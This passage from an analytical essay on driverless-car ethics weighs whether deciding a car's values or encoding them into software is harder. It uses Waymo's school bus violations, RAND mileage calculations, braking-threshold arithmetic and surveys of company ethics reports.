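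Waymo and the school district agreed that cars should stop for school buses, but they disagreed about how much service Waymo should give up until its cars reliably did, which is a question of values. The second premise is right that the engineers struggled to fix the software, but the violations continued partly because Waymo chose to keep its cars on the road in the meantime.

### Defects get repaired

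A better objection is that encoding takes a lot of work, but deciding is harder because moral disagreements last, while engineers eventually fix their mistakes. The Cruise problem doesn't need to be solved again, for example, but philosophers will probably still be arguing about the car on the bend in fifty years.

Engineers do repair individual defects, and they usually know what a repair should achieve. Everyone can see whether a car has stopped for a bus, but people who disagree about sacrificing a passenger have no comparable test.

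However, companies keep changing the software, and each change can break something that used to work. Waymo said its cars began driving off from school buses because of an improvement to another part of the system. Learned systems make this problem worse, because engineers can't tell from the code what else a correction has changed. Encoding is therefore never finished, since the company has to show again after every release that the car still acts on all the values it acted on before.

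Moral disagreement doesn't have to end before a car can drive, because an authority can settle a dispute well enough for cars to operate. The German parliament settled in law whether a car may take people's age into account, while philosophers continued to debate it. Engineers have no equivalent shortcut, because legislation can't fix a software defect.

The objection is strongest if "harder" means that people may never know they have succeeded. Even then, it assumes that engineers can tell when a car acts on the right values, which they often can't do for rare events.

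### How many miles would prove it?

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel before a company could show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. They published the calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

They used an American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. As with the 1,000 test passes of cyclists, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the probability of a death on each mile. For a very small *p*, this is almost exactly e^(−*pn*). The company wants a record so good that cars no safer than human drivers would achieve it only 5% of the time:

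e^(−*pn*) = 0.05

*n* = −ln(0.05) / *p*

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and *p* is 0.0000000109, so *n* is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That distance applies only if nobody dies. A single death during the test raises it to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it was below the human rate, the company would need to drive enough miles to expect about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

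Waymo's cars have now probably driven more than 275 million miles without anyone at the wheel. They passed 100 million in July 2025 and were adding about 2 million a week that autumn, and the fleet has since grown. In January 2025, a speeding car hit an empty Waymo and other vehicles waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco, killing a person in one of the other vehicles. The Waymo wasn't at fault, but the death counts toward Kalra and Paddock's death rate, which includes every death in a crash, whoever caused it.

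Injuries are much more common than deaths, so injury rates can be compared sooner. Waymo compared its first 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. It reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) includes the company's claim of twelve times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. These are the company's own figures, and choosing a fair human benchmark is difficult, but the differences are too large to dismiss easily. They are good evidence that engineers have made real progress on not hurting people, the most important undisputed value.

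Waymo's past miles are weaker evidence about the software in use today because, as Koopman points out, the company drove most of them on earlier versions. At 2 million miles a week, a test of 275 million miles without a death takes more than two and a half years, but Waymo replaced the faulty August release after 11 weeks. No version stays on the road long enough to complete such a test, so the company has to assume that each new version is at least as safe as the last. The school bus case shows how that assumption can be wrong.

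Careful road testing can also miss rare defects. Cruise estimated that a crash like the one in San Francisco, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It had driven about 5 million driverless miles by then. The chance of seeing at least one such crash over that distance was only 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower rate.

### What a good average hides

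Even a perfectly measured average safety record is little evidence of how a car ranks people when it can't protect them all. Two fleets could run the same software, except that in a crash dilemma one protects its passengers and the other protects pedestrians. If dilemmas occur once every 100 billion miles and each fleet drives 100 million miles a year, each will face one about every 1,000 years, and until then their safety records will look the same.

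An average can also hide a shift in who bears the risk. Suppose human drivers kill 60 people in vehicles and 40 on foot each year, and a driverless fleet would kill 10 and 30. Total deaths fall from 100 to 40, and both groups are safer. But three quarters of the victims are now pedestrians, up from two fifths, and someone might think the company had protected its customers first. A regulator could see this shift in separate figures for pedestrians, but would need another breakdown for every group the car might be treating worse. The smaller the group, the more miles the fleet would have to drive to produce a reliable figure.

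Some failures do not appear in crash statistics. Waymo's cars hit nobody when they illegally passed the school buses, so each pass added miles to the record but no injuries. Koopman reports that when an Austin television station asked about the latest violation, Waymo cited its low rate of pedestrian injuries. That rate can be accurate, but it doesn't include how often a car drove past a child who was about to cross.

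A crash can be hard to interpret, too. On 23 January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo hit her, causing minor injuries. The company said that its car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and estimated from a model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. Even if the model is right, it starts with the car already at 17 miles an hour, and a careful driver might have slowed down earlier with children and a crossing guard nearby. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, which a comparison of braking doesn't show.

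### A test of common sense

If a regulator can't tell from miles driven how a car ranks values, it could put the car in chosen situations and watch what it does. Julian De Freitas and colleagues proposed this in *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Commonsense Tests for Automated Vehicles* (2021). De Freitas's co-authors included Andrea Censi, who had worked on rulebooks, and Bryant Walker Smith.

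De Freitas and colleagues start from the human driving test, which covers only a few situations. Examiners presume that someone who passes has enough common sense to handle the rest. The researchers think examiners shouldn't presume this of a driverless car, so its test should cover common sense as well as the rules of the road.

They keep the idea from crash dilemmas that a well-chosen situation can reveal a driver's priorities. But they would replace the certain deaths and forced choices with situations a car might meet on an ordinary day. An examiner might roll a ball out from between parked cars and see whether the car slows down before any child appears. Or the examiner might block the lane with a delivery van beside a solid line, to see how long the car waits and how carefully it goes round.

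A test like this can detect a bad priority before it hurts anyone, and engineers can repeat it for each new release. It would also have suited the school bus problem, since driving past the bus counts as a failure whether or not a child is injured. The examiners would still have to agree on what common sense requires, which is easy with the ball but harder with the van because specialists give different answers.

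Encoding a rule is difficult mainly because each situation has so many variations. Waymo's session with seven school buses in Austin was roughly a practical test of this, and its cars illegally passed more buses afterwards. According to Blad, the company says its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If they handle 3,000 and fail once in 1,000, they will illegally pass three buses a week, twice the rate that Austin complained about. To show with 95% confidence that its cars fail less than once in 10,000 encounters, the company would need to run about 30,000 tests without a failure, and repeat them after every update.

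A simulator could run 30,000 bus stops overnight, but it would test only the glare, flashing patterns and children's movements that someone had thought to include. Uber's engineers, for example, hadn't anticipated a woman crossing outside a crosswalk.

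## Whether the two tasks can be separated

The person who chooses the 30,000 bus stops for such a simulator is verifying software. But if she includes hardly any children in wheelchairs, she has also decided how carefully the company checks their safety. Both arguments about which task is harder assume that deciding on values and encoding them are separate jobs, yet she seems to be doing both at once. Nobody can say which is harder if the two can't be told apart.

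### One group chooses, another builds

In the simplest picture, one group chooses a car's values and another builds them in. *Self-Driving Cars: Ethical Responsibilities of Design Engineers* (Borenstein, Herkert and Miller, 2017) describes a similar division among the people who make a car. A designer has a say in higher-level decisions, such as whether the car will rely on input from its user. A coder mostly implements what the designer specifies and is responsible for lower-level decisions.

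Under this division, a designer might decide that the car must leave cyclists 1.5 metres, and a coder would write the software that does it. But sometimes glare hides the cyclist's elbow, and the software has to estimate how far it sticks out. The coder can have it assume an average distance or a larger one, and the larger one gives the cyclist more room and oncoming drivers less. Few designers would have thought to specify which to use. Borenstein and colleagues themselves caution that the line between designer and coder is "not always sharp".

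In *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen ask how engineers and philosophers should design machines that make moral decisions. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they distinguish top-down methods, which program an ethical theory into the machine, from bottom-up methods, which rely on learning or artificial evolution. Top-down methods would separate the two tasks most clearly, since philosophers could hand engineers a finished theory. Wallach and Allen concluded that these methods fail because a machine can't compute quickly enough what utilitarianism or Kant's ethics requires it to do.

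The reviewer thinks they gave up too early. Pereira and Saptawijaya had already programmed the principle of double effect, which can permit causing a death as a side effect even when it would forbid causing the same death as a means. But they chose this principle because it matched judgments that people in many populations share, so they had also chosen agreement as their standard for a right value.

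The reviewer also points out that lifts are a kind of robot train, and have no trolley problems because they run in closed shafts. A company that kept its robotaxis to streets with separate cycle lanes would similarly avoid many decisions about cyclists, so what engineers build affects how many ethical decisions have to be made.

Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines* mentions two common complaints, that developers can't grapple with ethical theory and that philosophers don't understand the technology. If both complaints are fair, a company that divides the work by profession may have nobody qualified to choose the fallback for a hidden elbow.

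### Values in routine engineering

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher who worked in an engineering group at Stanford, thinks the larger ethical problems arise in ordinary crossings and turns. A driver creeping towards a crosswalk she can't fully see relies on intuition, but a company has to decide how fast its cars should creep, and that decision applies to the whole fleet.

Goodall argues more generally that all driving involves risk, and that distributing the risk among people is partly an ethical matter. In one of his examples, from a 2014 Google patent, a driverless car in the middle of three lanes has a large truck on its right and a small car on its left, so it moves slightly to the left to reduce its own risk. Many people would do the same, and the law puts few limits on where to drive within a lane. But a whole fleet that did it would regularly shift risk onto people in small cars,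 perhaps without anyone having decided that it should.

Goodall also imagines software that sets how much room cars leave pedestrians in each district based on the size of past settlements with injured pedestrians there. If people in poor districts had settled for less, the cars would pass closer to them. The engineers might have wanted only a realistic estimate of harm.

Heather Roff, who wrote the Brookings paper on trolleys, argues that the mathematics of planning involves moral choices. She expects driverless cars to use partially observed Markov decision processes, a method for choosing a series of actions without full knowledge of the surroundings. The software assigns a probability to each possibility, such as a child standing behind a parked van, and updates it as the sensors pick up more. It then looks for the way of acting with the highest expected total reward, giving later rewards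 less weight than immediate ones.

Someone has to choose how much less later rewards and losses count. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a child will run out from behind the van in four seconds, in which case the car will lose 100 points unless it slows down now. Slowing down loses it 2 points. If rewards and losses shrink by 5% for each second of delay, the expected loss from not slowing down is 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or about 4.1 points, so the car slows down. If they shrink by 30% a second, the expected loss is only 1.2 points, so the car keeps its speed. An engineer might choose the steeper discount just because it makes the calculation faster.

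Roff concludes that people can't "encode" ethics and wash their hands of it. Yet she also writes that they must first identify, contest and understand the values they want to uphold, so she still places some of the deciding before the encoding. Her argument shows that engineers make moral choices while they build a car, but not that making those choices and building the car are the same task.

### How sure must the car be?

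The probability at which a car brakes hard for a possible person looks like an ordinary engineering setting. Suppose a car on a busy road detects a shape that could be a plastic bag or a fallen pedestrian. Let *p* be the probability that it is a pedestrian, *H* the harm of hitting one, and *C* the expected harm of braking hard. If braking hard would save the pedestrian, and the aim is to minimize expected harm, the car should do it when:

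*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*

The main danger of braking hard is a rear-end collision. If 1 hard stop in 50 causes such a crash, and the crash is judged a twentieth as bad as hitting a pedestrian, *C*/*H* is 1/50 × 1/20, or 0.1%. The car should then brake for anything with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a person.

Engineers can measure the 1 in 50 chance of a rear-end crash, but they can't work out from measurements alone that such a crash should count for a twentieth as much as hitting a pedestrian. Crash records show how badly people are hurt, but not how many neck injuries are as bad as one death. If a rear-end crash counted for half as much as hitting a pedestrian, the threshold would be 1%.

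If the company adopts the 0.1% threshold, but the true chance is 1% when the software gives a shape a 0.1% chance of being a person, the car brakes only when the true probability is above 1%. It would do the same if its estimates were accurate and somebody had decided that a pedestrian mattered a tenth as much. A regulator who watched the car brake couldn't tell whether the software had made a technical error or somebody had chosen to give pedestrians less weight.

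Choosing the detector that produces these probabilities can involve values too. Suppose engineers test two detectors on 1,000 people, 20 of them in wheelchairs. The old detector misses ten people, all on foot. The new one misses eight, four on foot and four in wheelchairs. An engineer who goes by the total will pick the new detector, even though it misses one in five wheelchair users and the old one misses none. She may think she has only compared accuracy.

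People also cannot always settle the threshold before the engineers start work. Suppose a city council approves a threshold of 0.1%, and the car passes 500 doubtful shapes per kilometre. If the software puts 1 in 250 of them above the threshold, the car brakes hard twice every kilometre, and the council may well change its mind. If the detector ruled out more of the plastic bags, the council could keep the 0.1% threshold.

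### Linked but distinct

A defender of the simple picture can accept all this and still think there are two tasks. A surgeon knows the risks of an operation, and her patient knows how much he would mind a permanent limp. Neither can choose well alone, and the way the surgeon describes the risks may sway the patient. But what the operation will do and whether it is worth having are different questions, and the surgeon's training qualifies her to answer only the first.

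The car that brakes too late shows why the distinction is useful. If its probabilities are wrong, the company needs better estimates. If they are right, anyone who wants the car to brake sooner has to argue about how much a pedestrian matters. The car behaves the same way in both cases, so a company that didn't distinguish between the two tasks might try to fix the wrong thing.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, takes a similar position on AI in general. He separates the technical question of how to formally encode values so that a system reliably acts on them from the normative question of which values to encode. But he doubts the "simple thesis" that engineers can first solve the technical problem and then load whatever values people like.

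His reason is that the method used to build a system may limit the values it can have. Reinforcement learning maximizes a total, so it suits theories such as utilitarianism, in which people should also maximize something. It is less suited to rights, which protect a person from certain treatment however much others would gain. Engineers can add constraints to the learning, but they have to specify them completely in advance, and the trained system tends to satisfy them only approximately.

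The simple thesis is nearly true of the Munich planner, which lets people choose its weights. But they can encode only the values that its formula can represent. For example, no choice of weights would make it favour children, because its model of harm leaves out age. The thesis is mostly false for an end-to-end system, because engineers would have to retrain it if a parliament later required cars to give cyclists more room.

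*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adds that the choice of values affects how much data costs and how reliable it is, and therefore which technical methods are feasible. A carmaker can use its customers' cars to record how drivers pass cyclists, but it would need a separate study to find out how much room cyclists want. The company may end up encoding the drivers' habits because that data is cheaper to collect.

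*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a research survey, describes separating the two tasks as a convenient way to narrow a paper's scope, but one that obscures how they interact. The survey found less research on the normative task, deciding which values are right, and little of it had led to procedures that people could follow. This imbalance is weak evidence of which task is harder, since researchers may prefer technical problems because they can make progress on them.

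Separating the tasks can also help establish who is responsible. If a company records that its board chose the twentieth and an engineer measured the 1 in 50, investigators know whom to ask about each.

Separating the two tasks could give people an excuse to avoid responsibility. Borenstein and colleagues discuss the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose rear fuel tank endangered people in collisions. The philosopher Richard De George argued that engineers generally shouldn't have to challenge their managers' decisions, and that regulators were mainly responsible for correcting such problems. But people died even though the Pinto's engineers had met the rear-end crash standards of the time.

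Borenstein and colleagues reject De George's view. They apply rules under which everyone who designs, develops or deploys a system shares responsibility for its foreseeable effects, and involving more people doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility. So a coder who could foresee that the new detector would miss wheelchair users can't excuse herself by saying a designer chose it. Dividing the tasks makes it easier to find out who chose what, but it doesn't limit anyone's responsibility to their own part.

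### Where does specifying belong?

The 0.1% threshold is part of a specification, and writers disagree about which task specifying belongs to. Greene wanted people to make their values clear and consistent before putting them into machines, which makes specifying part of deciding. Borenstein and colleagues assign specifying to the designer and implementing to the coder. But Gabriel counts formally encoding values as a technical task, which makes at least some of the specifying engineering work. An engineer who spent a year turning "keep a safe distance" into a formula would probably call that encoding too.

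Which task looks harder can depend on whether specifying a value precisely counts as deciding or encoding. Suppose a company spends two months deciding to give cyclists room, twelve months specifying what that means, and eight months implementing and verifying it. If specifying is part of deciding, deciding takes 14 months and encoding takes 8. If it is part of encoding, deciding takes 2 months and encoding takes 20. For a whole car, building the perception and control systems takes so much work that encoding would probably take more effort either way.

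Whether specifying values counts as encoding or deciding also affects the argument about what is possible in principle. McDowell thought that no set of rules could fully capture a person's moral outlook. If specifying is part of encoding, his argument is a reason to think that encoding may be impossible. If it is part of deciding, people can never finish deciding, so engineers will never have complete instructions.

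One way to settle the matter is to divide specifying according to what would justify each choice. Crash data can justify the 1 in 50, so finding it belongs to encoding, but choosing the twentieth belongs to deciding because it also requires a judgment about how much different injuries matter. Some numbers are harder to place, such as the exponent *γ* in the Munich planner's risk formula. An engineer could defend a value of *γ* by saying that it makes the car drive more smoothly, treats people more fairly, or both.

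If people split specifying this way, deciding covers whom to hit on the bend and also discount rates, fallbacks and lane positions, which engineers often choose without anyone treating them as questions of value.

### How companies describe the work

The best evidence of how companies see these questions is several years old. In *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (2021), Martinho, Herber and colleagues looked for business or technical reports from the 66 companies that had a permit to test automated cars in California in June 2020. They found 86 usable documents from 29 of the companies and searched them for 21 ethical issues. They also reviewed 238 academic publications on the ethics of automated cars.

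More than half of the academic publications referred to the trolley problem, but none of the company documents described a dilemma of that kind. More companies discussed safety and cybersecurity than any other issue. None discussed fairness or discrimination, which would include a detector's failure to recognize wheelchair users. Even when companies wrote about an ethical issue at length, they concentrated on technical solutions.

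Nuro, which makes small delivery vehicles that carry no people, came closer than any other company to ranking lives. It wrote that in an unavoidable collision its vehicle could put the safety of people outside above its contents, a ranking hardly anyone would dispute. Martinho and colleagues suspect that Nuro could be more open about this because it had no passengers to worry about.

Intel presented a question of value as a mathematical one. It proposed using a formal model to set rules for fault in advance, so that investigators could quickly establish who was responsible for a crash. It claimed that a car using its system would always brake in time for a pedestrian unless the pedestrian was running "super-humanly fast". But someone has to choose what speed counts as superhuman, and a higher figure would presumably make the car pass parked vans more slowly. Never being at fault is also a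 different aim from doing the least harm. For example, nuTonomy's planner stayed in its lane and had a worse crash.

Companies also disagreed about whether a car or its remote operator should make the final decision. Mercedes-Benz and Intel favoured the car, while AutoX let operators overrule it. This system design choice can put people at risk. In Austin, for example, a remote worker's mistake led a Waymo to drive past a school bus.

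Companies write such reports for investors, customers and regulators, so a missing topic doesn't prove that their engineers ignore it. The reports also date from before robotaxis were common. When Martinho and colleagues collected them, only two companies had a permit to test without a driver in California, and none had permission to deploy its cars. Martinho and colleagues recommend interviewing employees and placing researchers inside companies. The 2025 interviews about the double line only partly met this recommendation, because most of the specialists worked at universities.

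Waymo set up a safety board of executives from its safety, engineering and product teams, according to *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design* (Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione, 2021). The same people could then discuss what the cars should do, what the software can do and what customers will pay for. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues approve of such mixed teams because they think nobody can separate engineering from its human and organizational setting. When the three independently ranked the ethical requirements for different kinds of robot, including cars, their rankings varied with their perspectives and experience.
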